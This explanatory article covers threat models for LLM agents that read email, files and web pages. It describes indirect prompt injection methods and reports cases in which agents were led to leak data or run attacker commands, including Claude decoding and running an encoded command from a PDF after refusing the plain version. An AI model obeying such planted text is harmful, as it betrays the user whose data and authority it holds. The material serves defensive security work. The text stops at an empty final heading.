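# Threat models for LLM agents that read external content: what an attacker can control and what defenders can assume

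## What are agents that read outside content, and what is a threat model?

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. Many products now use these models to read emails, shared documents and web search results on a person's behalf. Strangers write much of this material or can add to it, and text they plant there can change what the product does for its user. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection. How much damage it does depends partly on the attacker (what they can write to, what they know, what they want) and partly on the product (what it has permission to do, and which of its parts still work as designed during an attack). Engineers set out their assumptions about both in a threat model, which they use to decide which defenses to build.

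Some of these products are summarizers, which read content and return text to the user but have no tool that acts on the world. Others are agents, which run a language model in a loop and let it call tools, such as one that reads mail or one that sends it, until it has carried out the user's request. Anthropic's 2025 guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

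An office assistant that reads a user's mail, shared files and web pages could come in two versions. Version S only summarizes. For example, it can report the outcome of a forty-message thread in a paragraph. Version A can also send mail and edit files. Both versions may run the same model over the same inbox.

### The context and the loop

Each time the assistant calls the model, ordinary software assembles one sequence of text, called the context, and passes it to the model. The context holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of any tools, the user's request, the record of earlier steps, and any mail, files or pages the software has fetched. The software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model generates more tokens in response.

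A single pass can be enough for version S. The software fetches the thread, puts it next to the user's question, and shows the user the model's reply. Version A needs the loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and an office agent can work the same way. Suppose the user asks A to read the mail about Thursday's budget meeting and send everyone an agenda.

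1. The software builds the context from the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the request, and sends it to the model.
2. The model outputs a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs. Here it might name the mailbox search and the words "budget meeting".
3. The software runs the search and appends the result, say six emails, to the context.
4. The model receives the longer context and outputs the next call, perhaps to open a spreadsheet that one of the emails mentions. The spreadsheet's text joins the context as well.
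5. Eventually the model outputs a call to the mail tool, with recipients and a message, and the software sends it. The model then outputs a plain message to the user, and the loop stops.

A tool call is only text until the software acts on it, so ordinary code could inspect the call first and refuse it. Text that enters the context tends to stay there. Bolin points out that in Codex each old prompt is an exact prefix of the next one, so an email from step 3 is still in the context when the model writes the outgoing message in step 5. But when a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Bolin also says that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one turn. Any of them may bring in external content, which is text that neither the user nor the developer wrote.

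### No enforced boundary between commands and content

Developers label the parts of the context with special markers that show where the system prompt ends and the user's request begins, and which passages are tool results. OpenAI's interface ranks its roles, from highest to lowest priority, as system, developer, user and assistant, and developers train models to give the higher roles more weight. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence as everything else. According to *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026), one attention mechanism, the part of the model that relates each token to the others, processes the whole context, and the design has nothing built in to separate executable instructions from passive data.

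Older software had a similar problem, which programmers have largely solved. Websites send commands to their databases in a language called SQL, and careless programmers used to paste a visitor's input straight into the command. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL could read or destroy the database. Parameterized queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database engine never interprets the text as a command. Processors have a comparable safeguard, a bit that marks a region of memory as data so that the chip will not run it as code.

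Language models have no equivalent. For this reason, David C warns security professionals against the comparison in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The post argues that a model only predicts the next token, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix as SQL injection does. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia, the University of California San Diego and elsewhere, goes a little further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defenses that rely on the model to keep instructions and data apart. Both are judgments based on the architecture and the record so far, and nobody has offered a proof.

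However, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a test in which writing style outweighed role labels inside a model. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers for five different roles and trained a simple classifier to recover the role from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model. The classifier identified passages of the model's own reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. The figure was 83% when the researchers removed every marker, and 85% when they wrapped the entire conversation in the markers for user text.

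The same thing happened with text written like a user's request. Even under the marker for tool results, it registered as user text in three models with a probability of 79% to 88%. An email phrased like a user's request can therefore look much like the user's own text to the model. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier showed the least confusion to 70% where it showed the most. This is only a correlation, but they tested the cause directly in a related attack that used text imitating the model's own reasoning. When they rewrote that text to remove its characteristic style while keeping the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

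Training does have some effect. In one of their experiments, an agent had to summarize a web page that hid a command to upload a secret file. The plain version of the attack worked at most 2% of the time on every model but one (gpt-oss-20b, at 26%). When the page also contained imitation reasoning, the attack worked 56% to 70% of the time. So training can make an attack less likely to work, but an attacker can make it more likely again by changing the wording. A boundary counts as enforced only if the attacker's choice of words cannot affect it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. LLMON, one attempt at a stronger boundary, puts every instruction and every piece of data in its own typed block and trains the model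 to execute only the instructions that an explicit call refers to, though the model still has to learn that rule from examples.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

A Twitter user coined the term "prompt injection" in May 2022, the same month the company Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI, but the term did not catch on until September. That month, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, was supposed to translate a passage into French but instead followed an instruction in the passage to output something else. A day later, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, independently proposed the same name and traced the problem to developers joining their own instructions and other people's text into one string. He wanted an interface with separate slots for instructions and data, like a parameterized SQL query. Four days after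 that first post, he wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to prevent SQL injection but not how to reliably prevent prompt injection. By April 2023 he had added a note that separate slots looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on current architectures.

In those early cases, the attacker was the user. A recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and people quickly got it to say absurd things by posting messages to it. This kind of attack is called direct prompt injection, and it mostly puts the developer at risk.

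Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, recognized that the attacker need not be the user. When an application retrieves documents, someone with no access to it can target its user by planting text where the application is likely to look. They tested this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose sidebar could read the page open in the browser, and found that it followed instructions on the page even when a human visitor could not see them. They also anticipated problems with both versions of the office assistant. An assistant that can send mail might respond to a hostile message by passing on private data or spreading the message to other people. One that only summarizes might misreport a document or omit an inconvenient source, while its user trusts the confident tone.

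The definition has since settled. In the version given by Choi, Kim and colleagues in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), the attacker is remote and cannot edit the system prompt or the user's request, but controls part of the data that the agent's tools retrieve. Whether the planted text must work as a command is in dispute; Choi and colleagues also count text that the model mistakes for trusted data, such as a forged sender name. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a system to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the system to approve it.

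Direct and indirect injection call for different defenses, as Siu, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*. In a direct injection, a legitimate user asks for something that higher-ranking rules forbid, so checking who sent the request doesn't help. In an indirect injection, the request comes from a source with no right to make it, and the wording may be innocent. One author went through all 45 injected tasks in two standard test suites, AgentDojo and WASP, and for each constructed a routine situation in which a real user would want the same thing done. For instance, a user might move money in small installments to stay under a daily transfer limit. These situations only had to be plausible, but that is enough to show that a filter that sees only the text of a request cannot tell whether the request is an attack.

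### The confused deputy

Security engineers met this pattern long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a story he calls nearly true from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its system's compiler, a program that translates other programs into runnable form, let users name a file for debugging output. The engineers had also given the compiler permission to write to its own home directory, because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the file for debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there, and let it overwrite the billing records.

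The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it used that permission on the user's behalf. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own permission and the user's, with no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. He also notes that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong later, when someone gave the compiler an extra permission.

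Siu and colleagues describe indirect prompt injection as the same problem in agent form. Version A of the office assistant can send mail and edit files with its user's authority, while a stranger can only put an email in the inbox. If that email contains a request for the merger file and the model outputs the matching tool call, the message goes out from the user's account and the mail server accepts it as authorized. Version S uses the same model but can't send mail or edit files, so the same email can only influence its summary. Upgrading from S to A is like giving Tymshare's compiler its new permission, because a weakness that was already there can now do much more harm, even though the model hasn't changed.

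Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, which are objects that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, but has none for the billing file and so can't pass one on. David C doubts that anything comparable can work within a language model, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". David C therefore advises reducing the likelihood and impact of an attack, and assessing the worst case as if the attacker had direct access to the tools. For version A, the worst case is a stranger who can send mail as the user and edit the user's files.

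### What a threat model contains

Designers use a threat model to decide whether to plan for that worst case. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) gives the standard definition for engineers who design internet protocols. A threat model describes the capabilities that an attacker is assumed to have, including information, computing power and control of the system. It also identifies the threats that the designers worry about and explicitly puts others out of scope. Excluding threats matters as much as identifying them, because an attacker with enough resources and determination can defeat nearly every system, and a claim of security without exclusions is meaningless.

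Rescorla and Korver use the internet as their example. Designers assume that the two computers in a conversation are uncompromised and that the attacker has almost complete control of the channel between them, and so can read, delete, alter and forge messages. Encryption and authentication are clearly worth building under those assumptions. They would do little for a user whose laptop the attacker already controls, a case the model excludes from the outset. Rescorla and Korver also describe weaker attackers, including one who can send forged messages but cannot see the replies. A stranger who emails the office assistant and never hears back is in much the same position.

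Most of the remaining vocabulary comes from W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from a group at the body that sets web standards. An asset is something of value. An adversary, or threat actor, is the source of the threat and has their own goals. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attack exploits. For the office assistant, the assets include the confidentiality of the user's mail, the integrity of the shared files and the accuracy of the summaries. The vulnerability is the missing boundary inside the context, and the attack is the planted email. The guide also lists four possible responses to a threat: eliminate it, reduce it, transfer it to someone else, or accept it.

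Engineers call a component "trusted" when the defense's guarantees depend on it working correctly. Together, these components form the trusted base. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the security policy and the code that checks each action in this base, but not the language model. Choi and colleagues instead assume that the agent's software, its tools and the outside services are honest and correctly built, and that the attacker can control only what the public can post or send.

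In a first threat model for the office assistant, the adversary might be an outsider who can email the user and wants a confidential contract. They cannot log in to the user's account, change the developer's instructions or tamper with the mail server. The defender trusts the mail server and the assistant's ordinary code, but not the language model. Theft of the user's password is out of scope. A full specification has more fields, such as what the adversary knows and how often they can try again, but these few are enough to show how the threat differs between the two versions. Against A, the adversary needs the model to produce one tool call that the software will carry out. S has no mail tool, so the adversary must either find another way to get the contract out or settle for changing what the user reads.

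## What must a threat model for such a system state?

An engineer testing the office assistant against that first threat model would have to guess whether the outsider can only email the user or can also comment on a shared file, and whether they can send one email or a thousand. If the assistant leaked half of the contract, two testers could disagree about whether the attack worked. A usable specification has eight fields to settle these questions: the asset, the attacker's role, their write access, their knowledge, the number of attempts they get, their goal (with a test of whether they reached it), the trusted base, and the exclusions.

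### The asset and the attacker's role

Which failures count depends on which asset the threat model protects. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) separates several properties that an agent's owner may want to protect. Instruction integrity means that every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user. It fails if the user asks for a summary of an email and the agent forwards files because the email contained an instruction to do so. Data-flow integrity limits where the contents of a tool call may come from. In the paper's example, a planted instruction in a log file makes the agent add secret settings to a report, which then goes to a teammate. The agent's judgment also needs protection, so that a paper under review does not get a better review by praising itself.

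A team that lists only instruction integrity might build a check that blocks every tool call the user didn't ask for, and consider its defenses complete. The log-file attack could still succeed if the user did ask for the report. Version S of the office assistant would also appear to the team to have nothing worth attacking, since it can't send or change anything.

The attacker's role is their ordinary relationship to the user, such as supplier, customer or stranger. This role can determine whether a piece of text is an attack. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a refund dispute. The user tells an agent to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which authorizes $899.99, but the buyer claims $1,074.99 in their evidence. If the agent pays the buyer's figure, that is an injection, because the buyer has no authority over the amount.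 If the user had asked only for the buyer's stated reason for the refund, a false reason would be ordinary misinformation, because the buyer is the right source for it.

A tester who doesn't know the roles can judge only by the wording, which Siu and colleagues showed isn't enough. Judging still takes care when the roles are written down. Two annotators checked 111 of these cases against three conditions and agreed least often (84.7% of the time) on the condition about authority.

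### Write access, and some notation

Write access covers the places and fields in which an attacker can put text that the system will read. Choi and colleagues have a compact notation for it. The software calls the model on instructions $I$, meaning the system prompt and the user's request, and on data $D = (D_T, D_U)$. The trusted part, $D_T$, is what the tools or the agent generate themselves. The untrusted part, $D_U$, is what outsiders can control. For an email, the mail service supplies the sender and the message ID, so they belong to $D_T$, while the subject and body belong to $D_U$. The attacker adds text $D_A$ to the untrusted part only:

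$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \,\|\, D_A))$$

In an instruction injection, the model responds almost as if the attacker's text were part of the instructions, as in $\text{LLM}(I \,\|\, D_A, (D_T, D_U))$. In a data injection, it responds almost as if the text were trusted data, as in $\text{LLM}(I, (D_T \,\|\, D_A, D_U))$. In both cases the text stays in the email body, and only how the model treats it changes.

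The symbol $\|$ means "with this text embedded", and papers differ on what embedding allows the attacker to do. In *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker may insert an instruction at one designated place but may not edit, delete, replace or reorder anything already there. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker replace the entire content of one data source, such as an email body or a web page.

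Whether an attacker wrote all of a document or only part of it matters for a filter like SONAR, which Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*. SONAR scores how well each sentence of a retrieved text fits the user's instruction and the surrounding sentences, then removes those that fit poorly, along with related neighbors. The filter can compare a paragraph inserted into a genuine report with the genuine text around it, but a document written entirely by the attacker has no genuine text for comparison, so a good result on the first kind of attack may not carry over to the second. The office assistant faces both kinds, because a stranger writes every word of their own email, while someone with permission to comment on a shared file can only add to it.

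### Knowledge and attempts

In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) classify attackers by their access to the model and their knowledge of the user's task. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, while a black-box attacker can only send it inputs and read the outputs. A single-task attacker knows the exact request and details such as file names, while a task-universal attacker has to write text that works across many requests. An attacker can have one kind of knowledge without the other, for example by downloading an open model's weights without knowing what a particular user will ask.

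A threat model must state what the attacker knows, because otherwise a defense that relies on a secret can look better than it is. Datta and colleagues give the example of DataSentinel, a detector that depends on a hidden key and failed 100% of the time in their demonstration of an adaptive attack. Hofer and colleagues assume throughout that the attacker knows the system's design, including its prompt templates and tool formats. They follow Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. *AttriGuard* (2026) contrasts a "realistic" attacker with an adaptive one who knows everything about the agent and its defenses.

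A threat model must also state how many attempts the attacker gets, because a resistance rate is misleading without that number. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had teams of cooperating agents search for text that would trick a model into making an unrelated tool call. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 87% of 100 scenarios when the attackers had 150 queries for each, and in 66% when they had the full 320. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found a far larger gap in *BrowseSafe++* (2026), where injections that worked on only a few percent of tasks when replayed unchanged worked on an average of 78.79% after an automated attacker revised them.

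A threat model must also state where the attempts take place and what the attacker sees afterwards. IterInject runs the same user task repeatedly, observes what the agent does, and rewrites the planted text each time. A stranger who never sees the assistant's output can't do that, but they could practice on their own copy of the product and then send one polished email. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) measure something close to this in *Agent Hacks Agents*. Their system searches for weaknesses on one set of cases, then gets a single attack on each new case, without feedback.

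### A goal that someone can check

A threat model must state the attacker's goal precisely enough to test, and "the attacker wants to steal data" is too vague. Hofer and colleagues use AgentDojo, a test suite in which ordinary code checks the environment after the run, for instance to see whether an email was sent. Kurakin and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model's next step contains one specific tool call with almost exactly the right arguments. The call can be harmless, such as logging someone's blood pressure when the user only wanted to book a tutor. Their test therefore measures whether the model obeys planted text, but gives little evidence of how often obeying would hurt anyone.

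*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) looks for exact strings, such as a marker hidden in a secret record. If the marker appears in the model's response, the secret has clearly leaked. If it doesn't, the model might still have paraphrased the secret, so a score of zero doesn't prove that nothing leaked. The benchmark also runs a matching case with no attack and subtracts the rate at which the marker appears there.

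A careless test can miss most successful attacks. According to Datta and colleagues, earlier evaluations of SecAlign, a method of training models to resist injection, usually checked only whether the response began with the attacker's task. But models sometimes do the user's task first and the attacker's afterwards. When Datta and colleagues counted success anywhere in the response, 37.98% of the simplest attacks succeeded.

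Many studies use another language model to judge whether attacks succeed, and its errors can differ between systems. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) works through a case in which attacks on two systems actually succeed half the time and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each. If the judge tends to count failed attacks as successes on one system and to miss successes on the other, the measured success rates can be 60% and 46%.

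A threat model must also state the attacker's goals. In most tests, the attacker tries to make the model do something unrelated to the user's task. Gong and colleagues also tested goals close to the task, such as changing a workshop's starting time from 10 a.m. to 11 a.m. in an otherwise correct announcement. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injection, attacks with unrelated goals succeeded on 3.2% of language tasks with three attempts per case, while attacks that introduced an error into the right kind of answer succeeded on 36.7%. A company whose threat model included only unrelated goals would have greatly underestimated this model's vulnerability.

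### The trusted base and the exclusions

The model is the most disputed part of the trusted base. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) trusts the agent's software and tools but not the model. It assumes that an injection can succeed and examines whether the surrounding software then executes the resulting tool call. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) describes the agent as "honest but vulnerable". *Agent-Sentry* (2026) lists the model among the trustworthy components but assumes that it may be compromised while it reads tool results. "Trustworthy" here presumably means only that nobody built the model to do harm. An entry that just said "model: trusted" would leave readers unsure whether the defense still works once the model has been fooled.

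Some assumptions are easy to overlook because they concern ordinary software. *SecPO* (2026), which trains models to resist injection, assumes that untrusted text may contain fake markers imitating a trusted prompt but cannot escape its own message and become one. So the code that assembles the context is part of the trusted base. If a developer put the trained model behind code that lets an email close its own message and open a new one, the published results would no longer apply.

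A threat model must state which attacks it excludes, because otherwise readers can't tell the risks its authors accepted from the ones they never thought of. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) relies on an auditor that reads the history of an agent's run, which can contain the attacker's text, yet the paper excludes attacks on the auditor. That is a large exclusion, but because it is stated, a buyer knows what to ask about next. *AttriGuard* excludes cases in which the user has handed the decision over, for example by telling the agent to do everything on a list that an attacker can edit. The attacker then only has to add an item.

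### What recent papers grant the attacker

The papers below all report either the share of attacked runs or cases in which the attacker reaches the goal, called the attack success rate (ASR), or the share in which the attacker fails.

| Work | What the attacker can write | What the attacker knows | Attempts | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (IterInject) | The whole content of one data source | The agent's visible behavior; not the user's request, system prompt or weights | Repeated rewrites until success or a stopping limit | The agent takes the attacker's chosen action at any step |
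| Datta and colleagues | Text at any position in external data | Model weights, exact system prompt, basic defenses | Trial and error, with no limit stated | The model leaves the user's task for the attacker's |
| Gong and colleagues | One added instruction at a set place; no edits or deletions | The user's request, relevant context and a correct answer; no model internals | Three, written in advance | Any of the three causes the specified error or harm, and a run without the attack does not |
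| Zhang and colleagues | A source that a vendor, buyer or contributor normally controls | The public structure of the environment; not the user's exact task | Text planted before the run | A specified wrong value or statement appears in the agent's action or output |
| Mao and colleagues | One designated place, or the user's own messages in direct attacks | The task context and which agent is under attack | Search on practice cases, then one per new case | The benchmark's own judge finds the harmful outcome |
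| Kurakin and colleagues | Text at a marked place in a tool's result | The agent's response and a score after each try | Up to 320 | The next model step contains the exact tool call |

Two of these papers report nearly the same ASR under different assumptions about the attacker. IterInject reached 47.8% against DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AgentDojo, with an attacker who controls a whole document and can keep revising it against the same task. Mao and colleagues reached 47.0% on average across their new cases with one try per case, but that average pools indirect attacks with direct ones, in which the attacker is the user. On the only one of their benchmarks that contains just indirect attacks, the averages were 25.00% for Claude Code and 20.24% for Codex.

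Mao and colleagues also tested IterInject's accumulated disguises on that benchmark with one try per case, and the success rates averaged 4.17% and 6.55%. The models and tasks were different too, so the lack of retries can't explain the whole drop from 47.8%. But a success rate quoted for IterInject without the test conditions could be off by a factor of ten.

The success rate that Zhang and colleagues report also depends on what the user asks for. Their attacker can't ensure that a request will involve the planted text, so each test pairs the attack with a task that does. With that pairing and no defense, attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time. If only one in ten of a real user's requests involved the planted text, the same attack would succeed on about 1.7% of requests.

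Repeated tries alone can produce a high success rate. If each independent try succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to an earlier comparison of two jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to comply with harmful requests. One scored 89% and the other 31%, but the first used the most promising of 392 responses to each request and the second used a single response. At $p = 0.01$, 392 tries give a 98% chance of at least one success. They also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a very random sampling setting and with no jailbreak, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model had scored 88%, though with a different judge.

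### Specifications for versions S and A

The two specifications below describe the same outsider. They assume that the attacker knows how the product works, because anyone can open an account and study it, but doesn't know what the user will ask or what is in the user's private mail. The limit of 20 emails to the real user is a choice, and a company whose mail filter blocks strangers sooner could set a lower one. The specifications don't limit practice on the attacker's own account, since the defender can't count on noticing it.

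| Field | Version S (summarizes only) | Version A (can also send mail and edit files) |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Accuracy of summaries; confidentiality of mail and files | The same, plus the integrity of shared files and control over what goes out in the user's name |
| Attacker's role | An outsider with an ordinary reason to write, such as a supplier | The same |
| Write access | Subject, body and attachments of their own emails; comments on files shared with them; their own web pages. They cannot change other people's messages or the sender address that the mail service records | The same |
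| Knowledge | The product's design, prompts and defenses; not the user's request or private mail | The same |
| Attempts | Unlimited practice on their own account, then 20 emails to the user, with no view of the summaries | The same limits, but the attacker sees any message the assistant sends them and any edit to a file they share |
| Goal and test | Mislead the user: the summary of a test thread gives the attacker's figure for an agreed budget, and the summary of the same thread without the attack does not. Leak data: a marker from the contract appears in a web request that the display makes | Either goal for S, or: the mail log shows contract text going to an address the user did not approve; a file changes in a way the user did not request; a requested message goes out with a wrong recipient, figure or attachment. A reviewer also reads outgoing mail for paraphrases |
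| Trusted base | The user, the developer, the mail service, and the code that fetches mail, assembles the context and displays the summary; not the model | The same, plus the mail and file tools and the code that checks permissions; not the model |
| Exclusions | Stolen passwords, a hostile user, tampered model weights, a compromised mail service or network; false claims by a sender that the summary correctly attributes to that sender | The same, plus requests in which the user tells the assistant to do whatever a particular email says |

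A tester can now report a result that others can interpret. For version A, the report might read, "In 100 test requests that led the assistant to open the attacker's mail, contract text reached an unapproved address in 12. The attacker could send up to 20 emails per request and had unlimited practice beforehand." If another team got a lower number, the two teams would first compare their specifications.

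## Which parts of the pipeline can an outsider write to?

The outsider in the specifications for S and A can send emails, comment on shared files and publish their own web pages. Real products often read from more places. An engineer can find them by going through the context in the order the software assembles it and checking where each piece of text came from. For each entry point, the threat model should state who can write there, which fields they control, whether the user would see the text, and how long the text lasts.

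Whether a user can see planted text depends on what the product displays. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies planted text as visible or hidden relative to a particular view. An instruction in an HTML comment is hidden from someone viewing the page in a browser, but the agent receives it if the software passes the page's source to the agent.

| Entry point | Who can write there | What they control | Would the user see it? | How long it lasts |
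|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions | The tool's publisher | Names, descriptions and input formats | Only if the product displays them | As long as the user keeps the tool |
| Installable skills (packaged instructions for a kind of task) | The publisher, or anyone who alters a copy before the user installs it | All the instructions | Yes, if they open the file, but not invisible characters | As long as the user keeps the skill |
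| The user's request | In some products, anyone who sends a link that fills it in | The whole request | Perhaps, after clicking | That session |
| Web pages | The site's owner | Everything in the page's source | Only what the browser displays | Until the owner changes the page |
| Comments and reviews | Any visitor who may post | The text of the post | Usually | Until someone deletes the post |
| Email | Anyone who knows the address | Subject, body, attachments and many headers | Yes, except hidden text | Until someone deletes the message |
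| Shared documents | Anyone with permission to edit or comment | Anything from one comment to the whole file | Usually, except hidden text | Until someone removes the text |
| Code repositories and issues | Anyone, for issues on a public project; contributors, for the code | The issue's title and text, or the files they contribute | Yes, if they read it | Until someone removes it |
| Search indexes | Anyone who can add to the documents behind the index | The text of their own documents | Only if the product displays the passages | Until the software updates the index |
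| Other tool results | Whoever supplies the data | Some or all of the returned values | Only if the product displays the raw result | As long as the data stays there |
| Images and screen content | Whoever supplies the picture or the text on the screen | Visible text and, for files, metadata | The text, but usually not the metadata | As long as the image or text stays there |
| Messages from other agents | Indirectly, anyone whose text those agents read | Whatever the other agents pass on | Only if the product displays them | Usually that session |
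| Stored memory | Indirectly, anyone whose text the assistant reads | The content of stored entries | Perhaps a short notice | Until someone deletes the entry |

### Text that arrives before any tool runs

The model uses the tool descriptions in its context to choose between tools. *SPA* (2026), which proposes a secure design for agents, treats these descriptions as a separate attack surface because a malicious one can influence the model before any tool has returned a result. In an example from *Subverting Tool Arguments* (2026), the user wants to read a harmless report, but an attacker has altered the description of the file-reading tool. The altered description can affect which tool the model picks and what inputs it supplies. Providers usually limit the length of descriptions, so the attack makes small changes to a genuine description instead of adding a long instruction.

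The publisher of a tool can edit its description, but a stranger who emails the office assistant can't. Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside services. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a malicious MCP server that an agent cannot tell from a legitimate one. The server steals data through instructions in its tool descriptions.

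Skill publishers can do even more. Chang and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the attacker added instructions in invisible Unicode characters to a genuine security skill from OpenAI's curated collection. When a user invoked the installed skill in Claude, the hidden text directed Claude to run a command the attacker had chosen. Someone who read the file beforehand would have seen only the original skill. Attacks like these depend on misplaced trust in a supplier, so the outsider in our specifications couldn't carry them out alone.

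That outsider might, however, be able to write the user's request. Definitions of indirect prompt injection usually rule this out, but Microsoft's Copilot Enterprise Search accepted prompt text through a parameter in a web address, so an attacker could put a request in a link and wait for someone to click it. The Cloud Security Alliance describes an attack, SearchLeak, that combined this weakness with two others to extract emails and security codes from a victim's account after a single click. Microsoft has since fixed the problem.

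### One email, field by field

The mail service sets some fields in an email record, and the sender sets others. The table below shows an invented message from a supplier. Its fields come from Google's *REST Resource*, the reference page for Gmail messages, with two standard headers added.

| Field | Example | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Message ID | 18f2c7 | Gmail |
| Thread ID | 18f1a0 | Gmail, though its rules for adding a message to a thread also use the subject and reply headers |
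| Labels | Inbox | Gmail or the mailbox's owner |
| Internal date | June 3, 09:14 | Gmail; normally the time it accepted the message |
| Date header | June 1, 08:00 | The sender |
| From: display name | Dana Ortiz, Finance | The sender |
| From: address | dana@supplier.example | The sender, though the receiving service can check the domain, the part after the @ |
| Authentication-Results header | Pass for supplier.example | The receiving service, if it follows the standard |
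| To and Subject | Revised budget | The sender |
| Snippet | Hi, the new figures are… | Gmail, which copies it from the message text |
| Body | The full message | The sender |
| Attachment name and contents | budget.xlsx | The sender |

Gmail generates the snippet from the sender's words, so an engineer who trusted every field that Gmail generates would let the attacker's text through. The internal date can also be unsafe to trust. Google calls it more reliable than the Date header, but a program that imports old mail can set it from that header.

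For ordinary email, Choi and colleagues are only partly right to count the sender as trusted data. The current standard for checking the From header, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), covers only the domain. A pass means that the domain's owner authorized its use for that message. The check doesn't verify the display name or detect lookalike domains. Kucherawy, in *Authentication-Results Header Field*, gives the example of an attacker who registers examp1e.com, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, and sends correctly signed mail from it, which passes the check.

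A pass also gives no assurance about the message's content, and the receiving service may still deliver a message that fails. The assistant's ordinary code therefore needs the result of the check. The receiving service can record it in the Authentication-Results header, but a sender can include a forged one. Kucherawy requires the receiving service to delete forged headers that name its own organization as their source. Other software should ignore the header until an administrator has confirmed that the service does this. In the specifications for S and A, the sender address that the mail service records is therefore evidence of the domain at most, not of the person named beside it.

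Attackers have the most control over the message body, where they can imitate the fields they can't set and hide text. Willison's *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* links to a 2024 demonstration by Michael Bargury in which hidden text in an email triggered data theft when the user asked Copilot to summarize the message.

Engineers sometimes classify whole tools instead of fields. *Agent-Sentry* treats an email agent's tools for listing contacts and drafts as trusted, because the mail program manages that data itself, and its tools for reading messages and attachments as untrusted. This works less well when a draft reply quotes a stranger's email, since the trusted tool would return the stranger's words. Recording where each piece of text came from is safer.

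### Web pages, files and images

A site's owner controls everything an agent receives from the site. A visitor may control only a comment or a review, but that can be enough for an attack. Choi and colleagues planted text in a part of a site that accepts user posts and got three web agents (Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser) to click page elements that the attacker had chosen.

An attacker can also spread an attack over several pages. Chang and colleagues describe such an attack on Devin, a coding agent. The first page led Devin to start a local web server that exposed its files, then sent it to a second page, which led it to open the server to the internet and leak the address. A filter that checks each page separately could miss the danger, so a threat model should specify how many pages or messages the attacker can plant.

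An attacker may need to control only a small part of a shared file. Another case in the same paper used a single spreadsheet cell. When the user asked about a particular customer, the text planted in the cell made the model collect data from other rows and include it in its output, which the macOS Terminal turned into a network request. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a security researcher's account of flaws in Microsoft's assistants, demonstrates an attack from a shared Word document. After the user typed only "hi there", Copilot searched the mailbox for a particular email and leaked its contents to an outside server. Microsoft fixed this leak in March 2026.

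Images can carry text in the picture or in the file's metadata. Chang and colleagues constructed an example in which an image attached to an email has instructions in its metadata. The instructions would reach an assistant only if its software reads metadata. Agents that operate a computer can also act on text that people can see but most can't understand. After rejecting a destructive command in plain text, Claude decoded and ran an encoded command from the setup instructions in a PDF.

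### The GitHub issue

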